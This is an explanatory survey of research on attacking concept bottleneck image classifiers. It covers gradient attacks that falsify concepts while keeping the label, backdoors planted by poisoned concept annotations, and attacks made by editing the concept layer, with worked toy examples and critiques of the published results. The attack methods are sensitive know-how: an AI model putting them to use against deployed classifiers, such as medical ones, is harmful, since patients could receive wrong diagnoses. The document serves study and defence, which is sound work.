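# Adversarial and backdoor attacks on concept bottleneck models

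## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what could an attacker want from it?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two stages. It first predicts from an input, usually an image, whether certain concepts are present, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", which people have named in advance. It then computes its answer using only those predictions. A CBM for identifying birds, for example, predicts plumage and beak attributes from a photograph, then predicts the species from those attributes. An ordinary image classifier gets from pixels to species through layers whose values have no agreed meaning. Researchers were already building two-stage models for face recognition and animal identification in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with modern networks, and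 the work on attacks starts from its definition.

### The model and its training

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The concept predictor g maps an input x to a concept vector, which lists a value for every concept, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The label predictor f maps the concept vector to a label. (Some later papers swap the two letters.)

A toy example shows the arithmetic. Take a bird classifier with four concepts: dark wing, hooked bill, white breast and long tail. Its label predictor computes

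score = 2 × dark wing + 3 × hooked bill − 1 × white breast + 0 × long tail − 1.5

and a positive score means "hawk". A bird with the concept vector (1, 1, 0, 1) has a dark wing, a hooked bill, no white breast and a long tail. It scores 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5, so the model outputs "hawk". Anyone reading the vector will find the long tail there, but its weight is zero and it has no bearing on the answer. The toy is tiny, though its form is realistic enough: for their bird data Koh and colleagues also use a single linear layer as f, with 112 concepts and 200 species.

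Training requires examples with three parts: an input x, its annotated concepts c and its label y. The label loss measures how far f(g(x)) is from y, and the concept loss measures how far each predicted concept is from its annotation. In joint training, an optimiser adjusts f and g together to minimise, over all training examples,

label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

The constant λ controls how heavily training penalizes concept errors. When it is small, g can depart from a concept's annotated meaning wherever that improves label prediction. Sequential training first trains g to match the annotations, then trains f to predict labels from g's outputs, so the label loss never shapes the concepts. Koh and colleagues also tried an independent version, in which f learns from the true annotations and receives g's imperfect predictions only at test time.

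The bottleneck lowers accuracy somewhat on bird images. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images and the sequential model 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. Both bottleneck models got only about 3% of the individual concepts wrong. On knee X-rays, both bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network.

Annotating concepts takes a lot of work, and newer variants avoid much of it. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a trained network. A label-free CBM, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes it, takes its concepts from a language model. It then learns the concept layer by matching the scores of CLIP, a network that rates how well a text fits an image.

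### Why people want to read the middle layer

Koh and colleagues motivate the design with a radiologist who grades knee osteoarthritis alongside a model. The radiologist can check whether the model predicted a bone spur. If the "spur" is really an image artefact, the radiologist can overwrite that value and let f recompute the grade. They call this a test-time intervention. In the toy model, suppose g misses both the dark wing and the hooked bill and outputs (0, 0, 0, 1). The score is −1.5, so the model does not predict "hawk". If a birdwatcher sets hooked bill to 1, the score rises to 1.5 and the label changes to "hawk".

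To measure the benefit, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concept values with the annotated ones. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Corrections also helped on birds, but the simulation had to correct several groups of related attributes before the gain became large. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic.

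Being able to inspect the concept layer can also lead people to trust the model more generally. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) argue against what they describe as a consensus that models interpretable by design are safer. An experiment by Koh and colleagues gives that consensus some support. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. But the experiment didn't include an attacker, and Koh and colleagues warn that the advantage depends on which concepts the model has and what changes in the images.

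Even without an attacker, the concept values can mislead. A value such as 0.83 can hold more information than a yes or a no, and during training g can use it to encode extra information about the image, which researchers call leakage. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, f then relies on the leaked information instead of the concept, which makes the concept values harder to interpret and correct. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that concept predictions, when traced back to the image, did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a later experiment in which models kept predicting values for a concept after researchers masked the part of the image that contained it. If g computes "hooked bill" partly from pixels that have nothing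 to do with the bill, an attacker who wants to falsify that concept can alter those pixels as well as the bill itself.

### Perturbations and backdoors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example. It changes each value in a photograph of a panda by at most 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network now classifies the panda as a gibbon, according to the account in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The limit of 0.007 is the attacker's perturbation budget.

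Finding such a change takes little effort for someone who has the network. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes the model's error grow. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full budget ε in its own bad direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss).

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label changes the image in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as the multi-step form of the same attack.

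Goodfellow and colleagues argue that invisible changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. In a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, changes of size ε that all push the score the same way move it by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by about 10.5, although no single value has changed noticeably. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With an ε of 0.25, at which people can still read the digits easily, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

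The same sum is much smaller for a label predictor with few inputs. Changing all four concepts of the toy model by 0.007 moves its score by at most 0.042. An attacker who perturbs the image must therefore exploit g, which computes each concept from tens of thousands of pixel values, to produce larger changes in the concept vector.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carries a special sticker. Such a network can perform as well as any other on the user's own test images, so ordinary testing may not reveal the backdoor. Even after the network was retrained for another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Baniecki and Biecek note that an attacker must influence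 the training process or the training data to plant a backdoor. An adversarial perturbation doesn't require access to training, because it exploits weaknesses the finished model already has.

### What the attacker touches, and to what end

An attacker can change three things in a CBM: the input image, the concept annotations used for training, which an ordinary classifier does not have, and the concept vector passed from g to f. Sinha and Zhang divide attacks into only two kinds, perturbations of the input and perturbations in concept space, and include annotation backdoors in the second. But annotation backdoors require write access to the training set, while changing the concept vector directly requires write access to the running model.

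Ordinary adversarial attacks aim for a false label. Someone attacking a CBM may instead want to leave the label alone and falsify only the concepts, by erasing true ones, introducing false ones or doing both. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a knee X-ray whose severity grade stays the same while the value for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone jumps to a very high level. Checking only the grades would not reveal the attack, but a doctor who trusts the concept layer might prescribe expensive medicines, or even surgery, for a problem the patient does not have.

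The other goal is a false label supported by matching concepts. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) imagines an attacker who changes "curved beak" to "straight beak" so that the model classifies a hawk as a crane, and another who suppresses "irregular border" so that it classifies a malignant skin lesion as benign. The lesion example is hypothetical, since Sridhar's experiments are on birds, but it shows the danger of a wrong diagnosis that comes with plausible reasons. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) also aim for a false label, but their attacker alters the training data. The attacker changes both the concept annotations and the labels of the same examples, so that a chosen pattern of concepts later leads to a chosen class.

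| What the attacker changes | False concepts, same label | False label |
|---|---|---|
| The image, at test time | Invented bone spurs beside an unchanged grade (Sinha and colleagues) | A panda classified as a gibbon (Goodfellow and colleagues) |
| The annotations, before training | Possible in principle: wrong annotations teach g a wrong concept | A pattern of concepts that triggers a chosen class (Lai and colleagues) |
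| The concept vector, at test time | Possible for anyone who can write to the layer | "Curved beak" becomes "straight beak" (Sridhar) |

Most deployed models would accept only an image, which limits an attacker's options but leaves both attacks in the top row possible. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, but an attacker without them may be able to use a substitute model. Goodfellow and colleagues report that the same adversarial image often fools networks with different architectures or training data.

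Poisoned annotations are a realistic threat wherever strangers supply the labels. The best-known set of bird annotations came from crowdworkers who were not bird experts, and only one worker made each annotation. Lai and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a small share of the training examples but has no control over the architecture or the training process. This attacker can plant a backdoor but can't enter the trigger directly, because the trigger consists of concept values and the model accepts only an image at test time. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their direct edits of the concept vector as a controlled evaluation. To use the backdoor in practice, the attacker has to find an image that makes g output the trigger.

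The attacks in the bottom row, which change concept values directly, are mostly unavailable when a system accepts only images. Someone who can write to the concept layer of a running program could probably overwrite the label too, and would have little need for a clever attack. The exception is test-time intervention, which gives users this access by letting them correct concepts. Concept-space attacks are still useful for studying an image-only system because they measure how far an attack on the image would have to move g's output.

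### The datasets

The recurring dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Researchers filter these attributes in different ways, so "the CUB concepts" are not the same from study to study:

- Koh and colleagues take a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows have black wings, all crows get black wings. They then keep the attributes that at least ten species have, which leaves 112, and Sinha and colleagues do the same.
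- Lai and colleagues skip the vote, so that two crows can have different concept vectors, and keep the 116 attributes that occur in at least 500 images.
- Sridhar uses all 312 attributes but only 15 of the species.
- Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, keep 15 concepts, chosen by frequency, and test a post-hoc CBM on images from a generator instead of photographs.

These choices affect how to interpret a result. Lai and colleagues' main bird experiments use a trigger of 20 concepts, which is about a sixth of their concept vector and more concepts than Zhang and colleagues use in total.

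Animals with Attributes (AwA) is a coarser dataset, with 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. Some attributes, such as "swims" and "eats meat", may not be visible in a single photograph.

The medical data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one time. The "36,000 patients" in Sinha and colleagues appear to be these observations. The label is a severity grade with four levels. The ten concepts are bone spurs and hardened bone, each on the inner and outer side of the thigh bone and the shin bone, plus narrowing of the joint space on each side. Radiologists scored most of these features only in people who had clear signs of osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some point, and Koh and colleagues set the missing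 scores to zero. The knee concepts are graded rather than yes-or-no like the bird attributes, so an attack on them shifts a value up or down a scale.

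## How can an attacker falsify the concepts without changing the label?

An attacker who wants false concepts under an unchanged label needs one small change to the image that achieves both. Sinha and colleagues, whose study came out as a preprint in 2022 and at the AAAI conference in 2023, state this as an optimisation problem. For an image x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

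the difference between the concepts in g(x) and the concepts in g(x + δ),

subject to these conditions:

- f(g(x + δ)) gives the same label as f(g(x));
- no pixel value changes by more than the budget ε;
- every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

### Erasure, introduction and confounding

The three attacks use different definitions of a difference between concepts. In all three, a concept counts as present if the model's value for it is at least a threshold t, which is 0.5 in the bird and digit experiments. In the formulas below, square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise.

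Erasure makes present concepts disappear. The attacker picks some of the concepts that the model found in the original image and maximises

Σ ( [gⱼ(x + δ) < t] − [gⱼ(x) < t] ), summed over the targeted present concepts j.

The second bracket is always 0, since these concepts start above the threshold. Each concept that falls below it adds 1 to the sum.

Introduction makes absent concepts appear. The attacker maximises

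Σ ( [gⱼ(x + δ) ≥ t] − [gⱼ(x) ≥ t] ), summed over the targeted absent concepts j.

Confounding adds the two sums, so the attacker removes true concepts and inserts false ones with the same perturbation. The preprint by Sinha and colleagues misprints this formula by running both sums over the present concepts, which would reward the attacker for pushing the same values both down and up. The conference version runs the second sum over the absent concepts, as the surrounding text requires.

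In the toy hawk model from the previous section, the bird's true concept vector is (1, 1, 0, 1), which stands for a dark wing, a hooked bill, no white breast and a long tail. Erasing the tail gives (1, 1, 0, 0), and introducing a white breast gives (1, 1, 1, 1). A confounding attack might give (0, 1, 1, 0).

These objectives say what counts as success, but an attacker can't optimise them directly. A count changes only in jumps. Lowering a concept from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the count at zero, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. The attack therefore optimises a smooth substitute, which the preprint's appendix gives as

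L = α × (label term) + β × (concept term).

The label term favours perturbations that keep the original prediction. For birds and digits, it is the score that f gives to the original label. For the knee model, which outputs a single number for severity, it penalises any difference between the new number and the original. The concept term pushes one targeted concept's score down for erasure and the scores of all absent concepts up for introduction. For confounding it does both, with a separate weight for each direction. The constants α and β balance the label and concept terms. Both are 1 for erasure, while for introduction the concept term has five times the weight of the label term.

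(The signs in the appendix are unreliable. Taken literally, its erasure procedure would raise the concept it is supposed to remove. The description here follows the stated aims.)

From there the attack works like projected gradient descent. It repeatedly changes every pixel by 0.0001 in the direction that increases L, for up to 1,000 steps for erasure and 5,000 for the other two attacks. It stops early if the perturbation reaches the budget or the label changes. The printed procedure doesn't go back to the last image that still had the right label, and the results don't report how many images kept their label. With steps this small, an attacker could keep the previous image, so the omission probably makes little difference to the success rates.

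### Why the label can survive false concepts

Many concept vectors produce the same label. In the toy model, the confounded vector (0, 1, 1, 0) has three of its four concepts wrong, but its score is 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the model still outputs "hawk". Of the 16 possible yes-or-no vectors, 10 give "hawk", including all eight that have a hooked bill, so an attacker who leaves the bill concept unchanged can set the other three to anything.

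The bird models give an attacker far more ways to change the concepts without changing the label. With 112 yes-or-no concepts, there are about 5 × 10³³ possible vectors, and f assigns each to one of 200 species. The annotations contain at most 200 different vectors, because the majority vote within each species gives all its birds the same one. Training does little to make f's outputs sensible for the other vectors. In the knee model, f turns ten graded concepts into one number, so an attacker can raise one concept and cancel the effect by lowering another.

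Keeping the label unchanged limits which concepts an attacker can erase together. In the toy model, an attacker can erase any one of the three present concepts without changing the label. The score is 1.5 without the wing, 0.5 without the bill and 3.5 without the tail. But erasing both the wing and the bill lowers the score to −1.5, and the model no longer labels the bird a hawk. A high success rate for erasing concepts one at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker can erase them together.

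The threshold makes it easier to falsify a concept without changing the label. A person reading the concept layer sees a dark wing at 0.55 and none at 0.45, but f receives the values themselves, and in the toy model this change lowers the score by only 0.2. For birds and digits, Sinha and colleagues count how many concepts cross the threshold but don't report how far the values moved, so some of their successful attacks may have changed the values only slightly.

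A later experiment supports the idea that which concepts are false matters more than how many. Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched concepts on and off in an image generator and checked whether a post-hoc CBM changed its label. The distance that the model's own concept vector moved explained the label changes better than the number of switched concepts did. They attribute this to the model relying on the concepts that matter for the task and being relatively insensitive to the rest. Their images were all artificial and the changes were random, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure how far an attacker could falsify the concepts without changing the label.

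Some designs deliberately let more concept vectors share a label. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) study a model that predicts attributes such as colour and shape, then combines them using learned probabilities. Their more robust version finds the smallest number of attributes, d, in which the typical attribute vectors of any two classes differ. It then treats every unusual vector within (d − 1)/2 changes of a class, rounded down, as belonging to that class. If d is 5, an attacker can falsify two attributes of a no-entry sign without moving it out of its class. This protects the label, as Chen and Zhao intend, but someone reading the attributes may still find "blue" listed for a red sign. A second stage that tolerates more wrong attributes also lets an attacker falsify more of them without changing the label.

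The points above concern f, but the attack also needs g to give very different outputs for two images that look alike. Sinha and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to a lack of variety in the training images. For instance, the bird photographs include many black wings but can't cover every combination of size and shape, and the attacker exploits the gaps. In a later survey, Sinha and Zhang make a similar point about the concept space, which they describe as even sparser than the image space. Neither paper tests this explanation separately from other possible causes.

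### How often the attacks succeed

Sinha and colleagues tested the attacks on CUB, the OAI knee X-rays and ConceptMNIST, a dataset they made from handwritten digits. ConceptMNIST is an odd test because ten of each image's twelve concepts name the digit ("is a 4"), which is also the label. The other two indicate whether the digit's printed form has curved or straight lines.

For each dataset, Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images and averaged the results over three random seeds. They skipped images that the model had misclassified or for which it got 60% or fewer of the concepts right. For the knee X-rays, where concepts are graded, they skipped images with a typical concept error of 0.6 or more. The success rates therefore describe images that the model handled reasonably well before the attack. The knee models' average concept error was 0.56 to 0.58, close to the cut-off, so this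 rule may have removed many of the X-rays. Sinha and colleagues don't report how many images remained.

The table gives their results for undefended models. The "label attack" column shows how an ordinary adversarial attack, with no concept term in its loss, affects the jointly trained model's concepts.

| Attack and measure | Dataset | Label attack | Joint training | Sequential training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
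| Erasure: targeted concepts removed | ConceptMNIST | 4% | 67% | 44% |
| | CUB | 1% | 66% | 56% |
| | OAI | 0% | 62% | 54% |
| Introduction: new concepts, as a share of the original number | ConceptMNIST | 53% | 114% | 71% |
| | CUB | 8% | 33% | 30% |
| Confounding: Jaccard similarity (lower means more change) | ConceptMNIST | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| | CUB | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Confounding: average change per concept | OAI | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.06 |

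The erasure rates come from attacking one concept at a time, with a new perturbation for each. The 66% for birds means that the attacker could erase about two thirds of the concepts the model had found, each in a separate image rather than all in the same one.

The concepts for the knee X-rays are grades, so none of them is ever simply absent. Sinha and colleagues therefore leave these X-rays out of the introduction test and count an "erasure" as successful when a value changes by more than 2 in either direction. They believe a change this large could significantly alter a diagnosis.

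An introduction rate above 100% means the attack added more concepts than the image had at the start. This is easy to reach on ConceptMNIST, where a digit starts with only two or three concepts. Under joint training, the bird images kept 92% of their original concepts and gained false ones equal to a third of the original number. Someone reading the concept layer would see nearly all the true attributes, mixed with some false ones.

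For confounding, the Jaccard similarity compares the set of concepts present before the attack with the set present afterwards. It is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. In the toy example, the model first reports a dark wing, a hooked bill and a long tail, and after the attack it reports a hooked bill and a white breast. The sets share one concept out of four, so the similarity is 0.25. The jointly trained bird model averages 0.20, which is an even larger change. (The preprint's formula has the fraction upside down, and as printed it could never give a value below 1.)

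In the preprint's confounding attack on bird images, only 31% of the original concepts remained, and the new ones amounted to 13% of the original number. So the attack removed more than two thirds of the concepts at once, about the same share that erasure could remove one at a time. The images lost most of the stated reasons for their label, even though the attack was designed to preserve that label.

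The comparison with ordinary label attacks shows that including the concepts in the loss makes a concept attack much more effective. The 0% to 4% in the erasure rows doesn't show that concepts are safe from label attacks, because those attacks aren't designed to remove a particular concept. In the other tests, the same kind of attack did disturb the bird concepts. It removed 23% of the original ones in the introduction test and lowered the similarity to 0.51 in the confounding test.

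Sinha and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible, but they report no test with human viewers. The limit on changes to the bird images is 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), nearly 30 times the change in the panda example. The limits for digits and knees are 30 and 10, which can't be on the same scale, and the appendix doesn't give their units.

The settings have another inconsistency. An erasure attack of 1,000 steps of 0.0001 can change a pixel by at most 0.1, so raising the budget above 0.1 should make no difference. But raising the bird budget from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the erasure rate from 65% to 99%, so at least some runs must have used more steps or larger ones. The results show that these attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed with changes as small as those in the panda image.

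### Is joint training really more vulnerable?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack than sequential training. They argue that the label loss, which shapes the concepts only in joint training, makes them more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the label.

The results on digits clearly support this. Erasure succeeds on 67% of concepts under joint training and 44% under sequential training, a difference well beyond the reported spread of 4 to 5 points on each figure. Introduction also shows a large gap. Both models had the same 3% concept error before the attack, so a difference in ordinary accuracy can't explain the gap.

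The evidence is weaker on birds. The erasure rates are 66% ± 7 and 56% ± 4, the introduction rates are 33% ± 5 and 30% ± 4, and the ranges overlap in both pairs. Even on ordinary images, the joint model got 13% of the concepts wrong and the sequential model 7%, whereas Koh and colleagues had reported about 3% for both kinds of training. Sinha and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.001 in the joint bird model and didn't vary it, so their experiment can't show whether the small gap under attack comes from joint training itself or from weak concept supervision. A joint model with a larger weight might do as well as a sequential one.

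In the knee results, erasure succeeds more often under joint training (62% against 54%), but confounding moves the concepts almost twice as far under sequential training (1.06 on average against 0.57). The concept that moves least shifts by 0.35 in the sequential model and 0.13 in the joint one. Sinha and colleagues present all three sets of results as evidence for their claim and don't discuss this reversal.

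These results give a hospital little basis for choosing a training method. Sequential training gives more resistance to attack on the digits, perhaps slightly more on the birds, and no consistent advantage on the medical data. The undefended sequential model is still easy to attack in every case. Sinha and colleagues instead propose a form of adversarial training called Robust Concept Learning.

### What a false concept could do to a patient

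A simplified model shows how an attacker can invent bone spurs on a knee X-ray without changing the severity grade, and why the damage may be hard to repair. Suppose that

grade = 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.5 × joint-space narrowing + 0.5,

and that a patient has no spurs but severe narrowing, with values of 0 and 3. The grade is 2. An attacker now raises the spurs from 0 to 2 and has to cancel the effect somewhere, so the attacker lowers the narrowing from 3 to 1. The grade is still 2.

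The doctor now has a correct grade based on two false findings. One is a spur that doesn't exist, which could lead to needless treatment. The other is a narrowing that looks much milder than it is, which a doctor who relies on the concept values might miss. Both changes are the size that Sinha and colleagues looked for in their erasure test.

Test-time intervention can then make a correct grade wrong. Suppose the doctor sees no spur on the X-ray and corrects that value to 0, as the model's design encourages. The narrowing value is still falsely low, so the model recomputes the grade as 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which understates the disease. The grade returns to 2 only if the doctor also corrects the narrowing.

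The numbers in this example are invented, and the actual knee model uses a small neural network instead of a simple sum. The network still outputs a single number, so an attacker can likewise offset a change in one concept with a change in another. The study has no evidence on whether this would mislead doctors, because no clinicians took part. A radiologist with the X-ray on screen may well trust the image over the concept value.

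### What later work has added

The 2023 study used one basic design of CBM. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reused its attacks on eight kinds of concept model in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks*. They scored, out of 100, how well the concepts and the label fit a set of logical rules, for example that two concepts occur together or that a concept never occurs in a certain species. On birds, the standard CBM's score fell from 96.3 without an attack to 77.4 at a moderate perturbation and 39.4 at the largest. Post-hoc, label-free and probabilistic versions also fell to around 40. The most resistant model, an energy-based one, fell to about 65.

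They also attacked a model that predicts a patient's early warning score from hospital records. Its concepts relate to vital signs, such as body temperature and blood pressure. The standard CBM's rule score fell from 95.7 to below 40, so the problem isn't confined to photographs.

The rule score measures whether the concepts are consistent, not whether they are true. An attacker who replaced a bird's concepts with another plausible set could falsify many of them and break few rules. Li and colleagues detect attacks by looking for broken rules, so their method can miss this kind of attack.

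Their evidence that the labels stay the same is also indirect. They state that the perturbations do not affect the final predictions, but their accuracy table for ordinary concept models covers only versions retrained on perturbed inputs. On the bird dataset, these models were right about 62% of the time without an attack and about 60% at the largest perturbation. The joint model of Koh and colleagues reached about 80% on the same dataset, so these were fairly weak classifiers even without an attack.

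Concepts can also go wrong without an attacker. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, applied ten kinds of image corruption, including noise, fog and missing pixels, to three CBMs built on CLIP. At the harshest level, the highest-ranked concept changed in 89–100% of bird images, averaged over the kinds of corruption. But label accuracy on birds also fell, from 75–78% to 16–29%.

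Random damage easily changes the concepts, but it usually changes the label too, and a user who notices the wrong label has some warning. The attacks of Sinha and colleagues keep the label fixed, which requires optimising against both stages of the model at once.

In one of the three models, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues also traced how a tiny change in a concept value becomes a large one. The raw concept values are so close together that the model rescales them before computing the label. When some pixels were missing from a photograph of a cockatoo, the top concept's raw value changed by only 0.00008, but rescaling turned this into a drop from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model changed its answer to "American egret". The researchers did not test deliberate attacks, but an attacker could presumably exploit a layer this sensitive.

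*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes the reverse attack, which makes images that look the same and have the same predicted concepts but receive a different label. The method is an ordinary attack on the label, with a check at each step. If the change is about to alter a concept prediction, the algorithm cancels or reverses the pixel changes responsible.

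In a strict CBM, identical concept values always give the same label, so an attacker can change the label while keeping "the same concepts" only if that means the same yes-or-no readings. In the toy model, the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.4, 1) both read as a dark wing and a long tail with no hooked bill or white breast. The first scores 0.5 and is a hawk, while the second scores −0.7 and is not. A person who sees only the rounded concepts couldn't tell why the label changed.

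## How far must the concepts move before the label changes, and can training increase that distance?

An attacker who wants a false label has to push the concept vector across the boundary between two labels. Sridhar's 2026 study measures the distance to that boundary and proposes a training method, SPECTRA, to increase it. When the label predictor f is linear, as in many bird models, an exact formula gives the distance.

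### The shortest move that changes the label

The toy hawk model has weights of 2, 3, −1 and 0 for dark wing, hooked bill, white breast and long tail. The bird with the concept vector (1, 1, 0, 1) scores 3.5, and the label changes when the score reaches 0. The most efficient way to lower the score is to change each concept in proportion to its weight. The score then falls by √(2² + 3² + 1²) = 3.74 for every unit of distance, so the shortest move has length

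3.5 / 3.74 = 0.94.

That move takes the concepts to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 1), where the score is exactly 0. Any further step in the same direction removes the "hawk" label.

The shortest attack makes small changes to several concepts, and its total distance is less than 1, the distance of switching one concept fully from 1 to 0. An attacker who can only switch concepts fully on or off has to move farther. No single switch changes this bird's label, so the attacker needs two, a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41.

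With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and its own score. If the model currently predicts class y, the distance to the boundary with a rival class k is

(score of y − score of k) / length of (weights of y − weights of k).

The numerator is the margin, the winning class's lead over its rival. The denominator is the fastest rate at which a move can reduce that lead. The attacker computes this distance for every rival and takes the smallest. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula for linear classifiers and extends it to neural networks. Its algorithm approximates the network by a linear classifier near the current image, makes the shortest move that would change the approximation's label, and repeats until the network's label changes.

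The formula does not account for limits on concept values. For a bird with the vector (0, 0, 0, 1), which scores −1.5, the shortest move to "hawk" has length 0.40 but lowers the white breast value to −0.11. If g can only output values between 0 and 1, the attacker can change only the wing and the bill, and the distance rises to 0.42. For such a model, the formula therefore gives a lower bound on the distance the attacker needs.

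How far the concepts must move before the label changes depends heavily on how similar the classes are. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues flipped one randomly chosen bird concept out of 15 in their image generator, the post-hoc CBM changed its label 45% of the time, and five flips changed it 80% of the time. On RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten easily distinguished classes with 18 attributes, one flip never changed the label and five flips changed it in under 1% of cases. A single flip moved the CBM's own concept vector about equally far on both datasets, 1.87 on birds and 1.84 on RIVAL-10. The two concept layers may not share a scale, but the comparison suggests that the bird labels change more easily because the species lie closer together.

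They also calculated how many flips a smoothed version of the model could provably withstand. The smoothed model classifies many randomly flipped copies of an input and takes the most common label. On RIVAL-10, it could withstand one to three flips chosen by an attacker, depending on the amount of random flipping. On birds, the average number of flips it could withstand was close to zero.

### Attackability and SPECTRA

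Sridhar applies the distance formula to a CBM for 15 bird species, with 312 concepts and a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network. The attack finds the rival class that it can reach with the shortest move and changes the concept vector accordingly. A move that only reaches the boundary produces a tie, so Sridhar requires the rival to win by a small fixed amount. With κ for that amount, the computed distance is

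(margin + κ) / length of the weight difference.

The attackability score is 1 divided by the sum of this distance and κ, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A higher score means a shorter move is enough to change the label. In the toy model, ignoring κ, the bird's attackability is 1/0.94 ≈ 1.07.

SPECTRA adds a stability term to the training loss. The term rewards the model for a larger computed distance, and a constant λₛ sets its weight. At λₛ = 0 the model trains without the defence. Sridhar reports these results:

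| λₛ | Computed distance | Attackability | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 2.196 | 72.2% |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 1.736 | 77.3% |
| 0.075 | 0.84 | 1.189 | 73.3% |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.507 | 70.7% |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 0.070 | 70.2% |
| 0.092 | 236.07 | 0.004 | 60.2% |
| 0.100 | 4,249.58 | 0.000 | 61.6% |
| 0.300 | 49,129,937 | 0.000 | 54.9% |
| 1.000 | 36,764,692 | 0.000 | 46.0% |

The two middle columns are a single measurement, because each distance is the reciprocal of the attackability beside it, apart from rounding.

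The result for the undefended model is plausible. A move of length 0.46 can't take a concept from a confident 0 or 1 across the 0.5 threshold. Spread evenly over 312 concepts, it would change each one by only 0.026. The shortest attack may therefore change the species while leaving every concept on the same side of the threshold, so someone reading the concepts might not notice it. In Sridhar's example, where a curved beak becomes straight, a reader could at least find the false concept.

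Sridhar reports in the abstract that SPECTRA raises the distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but these figures come from different models. The model with a distance of 4,249 has an accuracy of 61.6%, 10.6 percentage points below the baseline. The small loss of accuracy matches Sridhar's recommended setting, λₛ = 0.083, where accuracy is 2 points below the baseline and the distance is 14.3. Sridhar also gives a distance of over 4,000 for λₛ = 0.092 in the text, but the table lists 236.

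Even the 2-point loss in accuracy is uncertain, because the sample is small. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so 15 species provide fewer than 900 in total. If half of those were used for testing, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% would be about 2 points. The small sample may also help explain why accuracy rises by 5 points at λₛ = 0.004, although mild regularisation can also improve a model. Accuracy at the recommended setting is 7 points below that best result.

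Sinha and Zhang had already included attacks on the concept layer in their 2025 survey, although Sridhar calls it a previously unexplored attack surface. Sridhar's more distinctive contribution is to try to measure how far the concepts must move before the label changes, and to use that distance in training.

### Can the boundary be thousands of units away?

Concept values lie between 0 and 1, so two vectors of 312 concepts can be at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. A model with 61.6% accuracy on 15 species must assign more than one label. Every bird is therefore within 17.7 units of a bird with a different label, and the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so the nearest boundary cannot be 4,249 units away.

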